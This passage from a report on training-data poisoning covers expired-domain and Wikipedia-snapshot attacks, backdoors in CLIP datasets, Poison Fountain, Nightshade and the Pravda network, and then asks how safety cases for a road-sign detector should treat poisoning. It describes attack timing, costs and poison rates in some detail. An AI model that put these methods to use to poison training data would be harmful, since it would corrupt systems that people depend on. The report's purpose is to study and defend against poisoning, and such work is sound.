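Controlling 0.01% of any of the ten datasets, or about 40,000 images in the case of LAION-400M, cost less than $60 a year. Older datasets tended to have more expired domains, but new ones were vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, so 0.1% of it was already for sale for under $1,000 on the day of its release.

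To find out whether people still downloaded these lists, the researchers bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests, returning only a "not found" message. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

Researchers simulated an attack on a local copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images (0.00025%) and leaving the captions unchanged. The attack succeeded 60% of the time when the goal was to make a model misclassify one chosen image, and over 90% of the time when it was to have a chosen image flagged as unsafe.

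### The timing of Wikipedia snapshots

Developers who train language models on Wikipedia usually use a snapshot, a copy of the encyclopedia at roughly one point in time. When Carlini and colleagues studied these snapshots, Wikipedia produced them for the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month, copying the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. An attacker could therefore predict when Wikipedia would copy a particular article, usually to within about 30 minutes. An edit made just before that moment stays in the snapshot even if an editor reverts it soon afterwards.

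About 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit. From the edit history and their timing predictions, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. Estimates for the other languages they studied ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. They calculated these figures without making any edits. Account bans and editing limits would reduce the share, while repeated attempts on the same article could increase the chance of success.

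Wikipedia's human quality control does notice many bad edits. The problem is that it often works after the snapshot.

### Hashes, signatures, provenance and delays

The maintainer of a list of image links can protect it by publishing a cryptographic hash, a strong form of checksum, next to each link. The download program then discards any image whose hash doesn't match.

After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the maintainers of CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B added image hashes to their datasets. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the requests they had logged. However, three datasets released after the first version of their paper had no such hashes. The face datasets FaceScrub and PubFig already had hashes before the study, but only one of the six most popular download scripts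 for each dataset checked them.

Checking hashes also rejects many images that changed for harmless reasons, such as a website resizing or re-encoding them. Carlini and colleagues compared the original CC3M images from 2018 with a new download in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million were unchanged. A strict check would reject 62% of the surviving images and leave a third of the original dataset.

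If the running example's 100,000 road-sign images were links that had aged in the same way, about 12,000 would be gone, 55,000 would fail the check and 33,000 would pass. If an attacker had replaced 100 of the images, the check would stop all 100, but it would also reject more than 500 harmless images for each poisoned one. The developer would then have to recount the images in each part of the ODD, because the check could reject most of the signs from one region if they came mainly from a website that re-encodes its photographs.

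A perceptual hash tolerates small changes such as resizing, but Carlini and colleagues point out that attackers can design images to fool it. For a dataset this small, the simplest solution is to store the approved images instead of relying on links.

The maintainer also has to sign the list of hashes so that an attacker cannot replace it unnoticed. Provenance records and delayed snapshots address other weaknesses.

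| Control | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of each image | The image is identical to the one the maintainer hashed | Whether that image was sound |
| Signed dataset or list | The holder of the key issued it, and it has not changed since | Whether the key holder was careful and honest |
| Recorded provenance | Where the image came from, if the record is correct | Whether the source was honest |
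| Delayed snapshot | Editors had a set time to undo bad changes | Changes that no editor recognises as bad |

The first two controls show only that the data match what someone approved, so they miss poison that was already in a supplier's delivery. A maintainer who adds hashes years after a dataset's release may also record a poisoned image as the correct version. Provenance records, which EASA also asks for in its guidance, help only once someone suspects the data.

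On English Wikipedia, editors made about half of all reversions within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a delay can keep much of the vandalism out of a snapshot. Carlini and colleagues suggest holding each snapshot for a day and applying the reversions trusted editors make in that time, which would reduce the vandalism in it by a factor of five. Alternatively, Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order over 24 hours. If vandalism takes an average of 2.5 hours to detect, this would protect 1 − 2.5/24, or about 90%, of articles from a single badly timed edit. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues do not report a change to the procedure.

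### An accidental backdoor in CC3M

An ordinary outlier detector found a backdoor in CC3M that, as far as anyone knows, nobody planted. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) trained a CLIP model, which learns to match images with captions, on CC3M. They ranked the images by how unusual their features were and inspected the highest-ranked ones by hand.

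Some were placeholders for images that were no longer available. Others were near-identical pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption. These appeared 798 times, about 0.03% of the dataset.

Huang and colleagues then searched for a small pattern that would make the model match other images with the cake caption. They found patterns resembling the cake in their own model and in a public model trained on the related Conceptual 12M dataset. When they added these patterns to ImageNet photographs, the models matched the photographs with the caption 92% and 99% of the time. The resemblance makes it likely that the cake pictures caused this, though the rates alone would not prove it, since Tao and colleagues found natural backdoors in every ordinary model they searched.

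The outlier detector also found planted backdoors. With a small patch as the trigger and 0.01% of the images poisoned, its AUC was above 99%. Deleting the most unusual 10% of images and retraining cut the success rate of most attacks to below 1%, with little effect on clean accuracy. Detection was weakest for a clean-label attack on a different type of network, with an AUC of about 70%, though that attack succeeded only 19% of the time.

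These results are much better than those for the outlier filters of Koh and colleagues, which could miss clusters of similar poison. One reason is that Huang and colleagues compared images within small random batches. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a poisoned image in a batch of 1,024 has a 90% chance of being the only one, so there are usually no similar images to make it look normal. At the running example's 0.1%, a batch would contain about one poisoned image on average, still too few to form a large cluster. The method would need testing on road signs, because a CLIP model learns from captions instead of a fixed set of classes.

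In this case, about seven years after the dataset's release, security researchers detected the problem using a data-quality method. Removing near-duplicates would probably have caught the cakes much earlier.

### Poison Fountain and crawler traps

Some website operators now try to damage language models. The service Poison Fountain supplies faulty text and code for websites to show to programs that collect training data. Its stated aim is to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). Another tool, Nepenthes, traps these programs in an endless maze of generated nonsense, mainly to waste their time.

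In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched Common Crawl for eight addresses that Reddit users had disclosed as serving content generated by such tools. From January to June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three of the eight, including 495 from Nepenthes and only 14 from Poison Fountain.

One Nepenthes page also reached the FineWeb dataset. The page was nonsense mentioning the Red Sox, the Dutch and Las Vegas, and FineWeb's language filter rated it as English with 98.5% confidence. That rating was reasonable because the filter measures only which language a text is in, not whether it makes sense.

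Zhang and colleagues also collected 2,000 responses directly from Poison Fountain and ran them through public versions of the filters for several datasets. The table shows the share of text that passed the filters.

| Text | FineWeb filters | C4 filters | DCLM filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Unfiltered web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

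The unfiltered pages did badly partly because only 28% were in English. Most of the Poison Fountain text that the filters removed failed a rule requiring most words to contain a letter. The same rule removed real technical documentation more often, so these removals had nothing to do with the errors in the text.

The filters for the training data of StarCoder2, a family of language models for program code, kept 93.6% of the poisoned code, nearly the same share as for ordinary code from GitHub (95.0%). When Zhang and colleagues checked samples by hand, 66.5% of the poisoned code files were defective before filtering and 65.2% afterwards. The errors included misused functions and reversed logic in otherwise valid code. This result assumes that somebody uploads the poisoned code to a public repository, since StarCoder2's training data comes from there.

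Automated checks of meaning were not yet a good substitute for people. Zhang and colleagues asked six language models to find the defects and measured how well their answers agreed with human judgements, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The models scored between 0.16 and 0.57, while the human annotators agreed with one another at 0.92.

Zhang and colleagues showed that poison can reach training data, but not that it changes a model, because they trained no models on this material. The 14 archived Poison Fountain documents are far fewer than the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed for a simple backdoor. The operators' own announcements exposed the sources, not a filter. Developers could block the addresses disclosed in those announcements, but a secretive attacker would not disclose any.

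### Nightshade and its detection

Nightshade is a free tool for artists who don't want companies to train image generators on their work. It changes a picture of a dog, for example, so slightly that a person still sees a dog, but a model trained on enough of these pictures starts to draw something else when asked for one. The captions remain true, so the altered pictures are close to clean-label poisons. *Nightshade* (2023) reports that 100 altered images were enough for an 85% success rate against one widely used image generator, and that people downloaded the tool 250,000 times in its first five days. Downloads don't show how many altered images have entered training data.

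The same paper reports tests of several ordinary quality checks. One was alignment filtering, which developers commonly use to remove bad captions. A separate model scores how well each image matches its caption. At a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of clean images, the filter caught 89% of crude poison with false captions but only 47% of Nightshade images.

Removing images with an unusually high training loss also caught 47% of the 300 poisoned images. The other 159 remained, and the attack success rate fell by less than five percentage points. Replacing every caption with an automatically generated one hardly helped, because the captioning model usually labeled the image as a dog, as a person would.

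Counting how often each subject appears in the data was not a good way to detect poisoning either. In two random samples of 500,000 images from a large clean dataset, the counts for 19% of subjects differed by more than 30%. Adding 300 poisoned images changed the count by less than 30% for over 91% of the subjects tested.

A detector built specifically for such tools did far better. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) used the publicly available tools to make as many altered images as they needed, then trained the detector to recognise the changes. In their tests, it found 99.98% of Nightshade images and raised no false alarms. It could also remove the changes.

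This result is impressive, but it depends on having the attacker's tool. SAGE similarly needs a few verified poisoned images, which a public tool can supply in any number. If the attacker keeps the method private, the defender has no such examples, although Foerster and colleagues found that one model could recognise several different schemes.

Developers may be able to clean every image instead of detecting the altered ones. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that general-purpose image models, given a simple text instruction, removed six kinds of protective changes. This kind of cleaning would work against subtle pixel changes, but it would be less suitable for version C, because an accurate copy of a road sign should include its sticker.

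### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to influence language models through the web involves the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network has 150 sites, which mostly repeat material from elsewhere, including Russian state media. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to fill training data than to reach human readers.

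In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disputed this in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), criticising NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, choosing obscure ones and counting answers that had identified the claims as false.

In their own test, Alyukov and colleagues put 13 questions to four chatbots repeatedly from Manchester and Bern, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. All 34 answered narrow questions about details that mainstream media had hardly covered. Three questions about widely debunked claims produced no Pravda citations. The researchers therefore attribute the citations to "data voids", subjects on which little reliable information exists.

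The test was small and covered only chatbots available in April 2025, but it is still good evidence that NewsGuard's 33% figure does not apply to ordinary use. Data voids and deliberate manipulation are compatible explanations, since filling a data void with false articles would be a sensible way to influence a chatbot. An article on the legal-affairs site Lawfare argues that both play a part.

Neither audit establishes that anyone poisoned training data. The chatbots that Alyukov and colleagues tested could search the web, so one that cites a Pravda article may have found it through a search. To show an effect on training, researchers would have to switch off search or examine the training data.

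Ordinary filters might catch some of the Pravda network's output. Removing near-duplicates should delete word-for-word copies of state media articles, but it could miss translations because their words differ, and the network publishes in many languages. TildeOpen's developers instead filtered by source, excluding whole domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda sites. This removes the articles regardless of how well they are written.

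DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to Pravda sites among Wikipedia's sources. A developer who blocklisted the Pravda domains would still collect any false claim that a Wikipedia article had taken from them.

### The incident record

Public records of poisoning are often cautious or ambiguous. The AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm from AI, lists the Pravda case as "allegedly" seeding AI models. Its reports include PCMag's *Russian Disinformation 'Infects' Popular AI Chatbots* (2025), whose headline is much more definite.

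AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group that got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. This shows that false posts can reach a search summary, but it isn't evidence that they entered any model's training data.

None of these cases involves a dataset for vehicles, aircraft or medicine. Such datasets are often private, and a company that found poison in one might have commercial reasons not to disclose it. The public cases were also fairly easy to discover, because the tools had websites and the propaganda was meant to be public. Someone planting a backdoor in a road-sign dataset would try to avoid attention.

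If each poisoning has a probability q of being discovered and made public, the probability that n independent poisonings produce no public report is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If each poisoning has a 50% chance of being reported (q), there is only a 3% chance that five poisonings would all go unreported, so an empty record would be fairly reassuring. If q is 5%, there is a 36% chance that 20 poisonings would all go unreported. For a clean-label backdoor that nobody has triggered, q may be close to zero, and an empty record then provides almost no information. Even a triggered backdoor might look like an ordinary error, since road-sign detectors also misread signs by accident.

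A deliberate search provides better evidence than an absence of reported incidents. Carlini and colleagues looked for domains that had changed owner and now served different images. Among the CC3M domains with more than ten images, they found one clear case, in which the new owner returned an advertisement in place of every image. The case shows that a new owner's images can enter a dataset this way, although the owner here was not trying to poison it.

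By August 2022, 183 million images in LAION-400M had changed. Researchers examined a few thousand of the affected domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found nothing malicious. A large attack through expired domains before that date is therefore unlikely, but the researchers could have missed a small one among the more than four million domains with changed images. The search would also have missed an attacker who broke into a website without buying its domain.

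## Surveys of practice and the use of data-quality evidence in safety cases

Companies that find poisoned data may never disclose it, so public records are a poor guide to how often poisoning happens. Researchers have therefore surveyed practitioners, often anonymously. The surveys also give some idea of who can access the training data and which checks developers run. Safety cases rely on those checks as evidence.

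### What practitioners report

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed a machine-learning developer and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020). Three organisations said they secured their machine-learning systems against attacks, 22 said they did not, and three government bodies gave no satisfactory answer. Asked which attack would affect them most, ten organisations chose poisoning and six chose model theft, the next most common answer. The published counts add up to 29 although each organisation had one choice, so at least one count is wrong. Only five organisations had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. The interviews are now more than six years old, and none of the organisations made products such as cars or drones.

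Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners. Twenty-four had seen someone circumvent an AI system, but only five described an attack on machine learning itself, and only two of the five described poisoning. One of the two reported that employees at a partner company, who labelled the training data, felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. This resembles version B of the running example, in which an attacker mislabels stickered stop signs as "speed limit", but nothing suggests the employees used a trigger.

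Fourteen respondents considered poisoning irrelevant to them because outsiders could not reach their data, which was the most common reason given. Eight doubted that anyone would have a motive. Five relied on human oversight, and one of these wrote that "the training data is curated by us". In-house curation can keep strangers out, but it would not stop a disgruntled annotator or reveal anything wrong with version C, the correctly labelled speed-limit signs with a sticker.

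A later survey suggests that training data can be open to tampering even when practitioners say third parties cannot access it. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 practitioners about their data and models. About 9% worked for carmakers or their suppliers. Of all respondents, 71.6% said third parties could not access their training data. Yet at least 42% of this group took some of their data from public sources, and 10% took more than three quarters of it from them. An attacker could tamper with such data before the company collected it. The survey also found that 48.1% of all respondents fine-tuned models that someone else had trained.

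The 2023 survey also criticises poisoning research for assuming that attackers control too much of the data, typically 10% to 30%. This criticism is fair for many of the papers the survey reviewed, but it should not reassure developers much, because Chen and colleagues planted a backdoor by poisoning only about 0.01% of the data.

Wang and Groth (2026) interviewed 14 practitioners in the EU between April and December 2025 for *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*, the most detailed recent account of everyday data checks. Most worked in finance or auditing. Their teams used statistical validation, distribution monitoring, bias tests and human review, which they had designed around model performance.

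Records of where data came from were much weaker. Interviewees described traceability as "partial at best", and one said that reconstructing a dataset's full history would mean chasing "five different teams and seven different tools". Another team drew up such a history only when something went wrong. Under pressure to deliver, some teams gave staff broad access to data against internal policy. Several interviewees said they would block an outside dataset of unclear origin, but one of them might still experiment with it "just to see if it helps".

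Two other publications contribute less. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 professionals and found that concern about attacks was statistically related to a background in security but not in machine learning. This is weak evidence of a difference, because the sample was small and the p-values in one of the two comparisons were 0.035 and 0.056. *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list* (Markovic, 2026) reports on a PwC survey of 3,934 business and technology leaders. More than half of those asked about AI-enabled attacks put poisoning among their top five. The average company had implemented three of seven data-risk measures throughout the organisation. The only measure the article describes, classifying data by sensitivity, helps prevent leaks but does little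 against poisoning.

### The limits of self-reports

Two poisoning cases among 139 respondents is 1.4%. The respondents were not a random sample, but even if they had been, the true share of practitioners who would report a case could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 5%. A larger problem is that people can report only what they have noticed, and a developer whose dataset contained an untriggered clean-label backdoor would truthfully report no poisoning.

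Respondents can also confuse security incidents with ordinary failures. One participant in the 2022 survey described "something kind of like a poisoning attack", in which an over-represented family of malware had made a model worse. The participant traced the problem to a badly configured filter. Grosse and colleagues found that practitioners often did not separate the two.

Surveys are better evidence of what people believe and of whether a check exists than of whether it works. In the 2023 survey, practitioners rated, from 1 to 100, how easily they could assess the quality of their training data and how detectable an attack would be. The answers were spread around 50 and carried too little information, so Grosse and colleagues discarded both questions. They also say that nobody knows which quality checks companies apply to public data. Wang and Groth had no access to their interviewees'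 systems and could not verify what they heard.

Interviewees' admissions of weaknesses at their own companies deserve somewhat more trust than their reassurances. An interviewee has little reason to invent gaps in the company's records, whereas an employer would like to hear that "no one can access the training samples".

### How a safety case uses data evidence

A safety case starts with a claim, for example that a detector meets its safety requirements on UK roads, and breaks it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. It also states the context in which the claims hold and any assumptions the argument does not support.

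*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a general method for building safety cases for machine learning. Its six stages are scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with an argument pattern, a reusable template of claims that engineers fill in with their own evidence. In the data management stage, engineers define data requirements, generate the datasets, validate them and complete the argument about the data.

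AMLAS groups data requirements under four criteria:

- **Relevance:** the data match the system and the environment in which it will work.
- **Completeness:** the data cover the variations that the safety requirements mention.
- **Accuracy:** the labels and other annotations are right.
- **Balance:** each class has enough samples.

The method covers only the machine-learning component, and Hawkins and colleagues warn against using it without other standards. Their examples are documents on safety-critical systems, autonomy and clinical trials, and none is a cybersecurity standard.

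Clause 8 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers the context of assurance arguments, the categories of evidence, the roles of numerical targets and qualitative reasoning, and the evaluation of the finished argument. A non-binding annex gives an example structure. ISO explains in the introduction that AI applications vary too much, and change too fast, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk, so the document offers principles for building a separate argument for each project. Meeting its data requirements is therefore only part of the work, and an assessor can still ask whether the evidence supports the claim.

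### The BSI use case as an argument

Hawkins's road-sign detector for BSI shows how engineers can derive data requirements from a safety requirement on the road. They first decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable. From this they work out how reliably the vehicle must detect a single sign, and then how reliably the detector must work on each camera frame. It must correctly detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of the sign. The engineers translate this and two other safety requirements into a minimum score of 0.90 for mean average precision, which combines missed signs, false detections and position errors. Finally, they write data requirements that describe the images needed to reach that score in rain, fog and other conditions.

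A backdoor can slip through this chain because the targets are averages. Suppose the detector is right in 96% of frames showing ordinary stop signs but in only 10% of those showing a stop sign with the attacker's sticker. If one stop sign in 1,000 has such a sticker, the overall rate is

0.999 × 96% + 0.001 × 10% ≈ 95.9%

This meets the requirement. The derivation also relies on the vehicle seeing each sign in many frames. If errors were independent, the chance of missing a sign in ten consecutive frames would be 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. Ordinary errors are not fully independent, since fog affects neighbouring frames alike. A backdoor makes errors much more dependent, because the sticker is on the sign in every frame, so extra frames barely reduce the chance of error.

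Some features of the use case would limit the damage. A separate team creates the verification data, and the vehicle has several parallel channels of information. Hawkins mentions that a system might use its GPS position to estimate whether a stop sign is likely. A sticker would not affect a map that contains the sign, although the example does not rely on such a map.

The developers also use existing models that the data requirements do not cover. They start from the parameters of an earlier truck system, which they justify by the similarity of the driving scenes. They also use generative AI to add rain and glare, and check random samples of the results for relevance and accuracy. Neither the justification nor the sampling addresses whether someone poisoned the data used to train the truck system or the generative AI.

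The text never mentions poisoning. It explicitly leaves hardware failures and systematic faults in the computing platform to other work, so readers know to look elsewhere for evidence about those, but it includes no similar statement about attackers. AMLAS is a better model for handling this kind of boundary. Its first argument pattern includes an explicit assumption that engineers have correctly defined the safety requirements given to the component, and the guidance says that the wider system's safety case should support that assumption with its own argument and evidence.

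Among the other published examples, Abbaspour and colleagues leave attacks to future research. EASA does set security objectives, so an assessor can at least ask for evidence that they have been met.

### An argument for the running example

Suppose the developer of the 100,000 road-sign images claims that "the training data are fit for training a road-sign detector for the stated operating conditions". The evidence follows the four AMLAS criteria. The limits below are invented but plausible. The attacker has altered existing images instead of adding new ones.

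| Criterion | Requirement | Evidence | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Only signs found on UK roads, from a comparable camera | Sign list and camera data | Meets it | Meets it |
| Accuracy | At least 99% of labels correct | Review of 3,000 random images | Meets it (99.9%) | Meets it (100%) |
| Balance | At least 500 images per class | Class counts | Meets it (900 stop signs) | Meets it (1,000) |
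| Completeness | Images for every viable combination of conditions | Coverage report | Meets it | Meets it |

The obvious objection is that the developer could present exactly the same results for a poisoned dataset. Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. After the dataset passes a check, the probability that it is poisoned is

P(poisoned | pass) = P(pass | poisoned) × P(poisoned) / P(pass)

Suppose an assessor initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the data contain version C. Clean data and version C both pass the coverage check, so a pass leaves the estimate at 1%. The estimate is still 1% if the data pass all four checks.

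Suppose the developer also tests the detector on stop signs with stickers, and a backdoored detector has only a 5% chance of passing. If clean detectors always pass, a pass lowers the probability that the detector is backdoored to about 0.05%. But this assumes that the testers chose the sticker that triggers the backdoor. If the chance that they did is only 10%, a backdoored detector passes 90.5% of the time, and a pass lowers the probability only to 0.91%.

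The same reasoning separates the evidence that survives the objection from the evidence that doesn't:

| Evidence | Version B, from a dishonest annotator | Version C, from a dishonest supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Label-error rate | No help, as 0.1% is within the limit | No help |
| Coverage report | No help | No help |
| Source control | Little help, as the images are genuine | Helps if it keeps unvetted suppliers out |
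| Access records | Helps if they show who entered each label | Little help, as the delivery was authorised |
| Independent test data | Helps if it includes the trigger | Helps if it includes the trigger |

The label review still has some value for version B, because about three of the 3,000 reviewed images would be poisoned, with the same sticker and the same wrong label. A safety case that cites only "99.9% correct" omits this evidence.

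Source control and access records remain useful against deliberate poisoning because they show who handled the data and what opportunity they had to alter it. These facts differ between an honest and a poisoned dataset even when the images look equally good. The records still require trust in somebody, and Wang and Groth's interviews suggest that in many companies they would be incomplete or would have to be reconstructed afterwards. An assessor should ask to see the records for a few randomly chosen images before accepting a general description of the process.

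Independent test data also keeps version B's wrong labels out of the test set. A result from a detector built to find poison could strengthen the argument too, if someone had measured its performance on similar poison at a similar rate.

The claim is also too narrow for a detector like the one in the BSI use case. Evidence about 100,000 images does not cover the data a pretrained model was originally trained on, and nearly half of the respondents to the 2023 survey fine-tuned such models.

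### Whether data-quality evidence gives false reassurance

One view is that the standards deliberately treat data quality and attacks separately, and that they mislead nobody who follows both parts. Their wording mostly supports this. Article 10 of the EU AI Act covers data quality and Article 15 covers attacks, EASA refers readers from one topic to the other, and vehicle makers have their own cybersecurity standard. The BSI use case never claims that its data are free of poison, and it says that it does not address every requirement of ISO/PAS 8800, so readers should not take the omission as assurance. On this view, a company that presents a label-error rate as protection against attackers has misused the standard.

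The opposing view is that people read data-quality conformity as covering poisoning, regardless of what is written in the documents. There are examples, such as Automotive IQ's unsupported statement that ISO/PAS 8800 addresses cybersecurity. In Grosse and colleagues' 2022 survey, five respondents dismissed evasion, an attack on the inputs of a finished model, for reasons that concerned the training data. One of them wrote that "training data is usually high quality". This is a fairly clear example of false reassurance, though it concerns evasion rather than poisoning.

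People also tend to assume that somebody else has dealt with the problem. Many of the security analysts Kumar and colleagues interviewed expected popular machine-learning libraries to be secure against manipulation. One of Wang and Groth's interviewees described compliance procedures that the data team expected the legal team to check, while the legal team believed the data team was responsible for them. A data team and a security team could easily make the same mistake.

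These examples show that the misreading occurs, but not how common it is. The 2020 and 2022 surveys predate ISO/PAS 8800, so they cannot show how engineers read it. None of the examples involves an assessor who accepted a label-error rate or a coverage report as proof that the data had not been poisoned.

The first view is right about the texts, but it depends on companies following both parts. In 2020, most organisations in Kumar and colleagues' sample did not secure their machine-learning systems at all. This has probably improved, but Markovic reports that half of the security and technology executives in the 2026 survey still ranked attacks on AI systems among their five largest gaps in preparedness. If a company followed only the safety part, nothing in the BSI example would reveal the omission.

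The use case's treatment of testing is the best argument for the second view. The tests Hawkins describes cover accuracy and difficult conditions such as fog and low light. They are good tests, but a reader could conclude that they also meet the requirement about unintended functionality, which should cover backdoors. One sentence assigning poisoning to a named security document would be enough to prevent this misreading.

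### Joining safety and security arguments

Among the guidance documents, EASA's comes closest to a joint argument, because EASA asks applicants to verify each security control against the specific threat. The draft European standard on datasets only refers readers to cybersecurity.

Security researchers have proposed evidence that a joint argument could use. Kumar and colleagues recommend that developers run known attacks on their own systems and confirm that the attacks appear in the logs. They also recommend red teaming, in which an independent team tries to break the system by any available means. In the running example, such a team could send stickered speed-limit signs through a supplier's normal delivery channel and see whether anyone objects. Grosse and colleagues add that a risk assessment has to consider the specific application and its deployment, because an attack that is easy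 in one setting may be impossible in another.

Applied to the road-sign detector, these ideas lead to an argument with three claims in place of the single claim about fitness:

1. **Accidental defects are within the stated limits.** The four AMLAS criteria and their usual evidence support this claim well.
2. **Nobody is likely to have planted enough poison to create a backdoor.** The evidence would include vetted sources, signed deliveries, access records for labels, the origin of any pretrained model, and the results of planting known clean-label and dirty-label poison in a copy of the dataset.
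3. **A backdoor that got in anyway would be unlikely to cause an accident.** The evidence would include tests on stop signs with many kinds of sticker, and a second source of information, such as a map, that does not depend on the same training data.

The safety team can be responsible for the first claim and the security team for the second, but they have to write the third together. If the second claim stays in a separate security document, the safety case should include it as an assumption and cite the supporting evidence.

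Numerical targets will be harder to set for the second claim than for the first, because engineers can estimate missed stop signs from miles driven but have no comparable statistics on dishonest suppliers. Most of the argument for the second claim will have to be qualitative, and its strength will depend on how thoroughly someone has tried to defeat the controls.

The assurance argument also needs updating as the training data changes. ISO/PAS 8800 has a section on re-evaluating the argument periodically, and the data flywheel that Abbaspour and colleagues describe keeps adding newly labelled images to the training data. A new delivery can come from an unvetted supplier without changing the label-error rate or the coverage report, so a change of source should trigger a review even when every quality measure stays the same.
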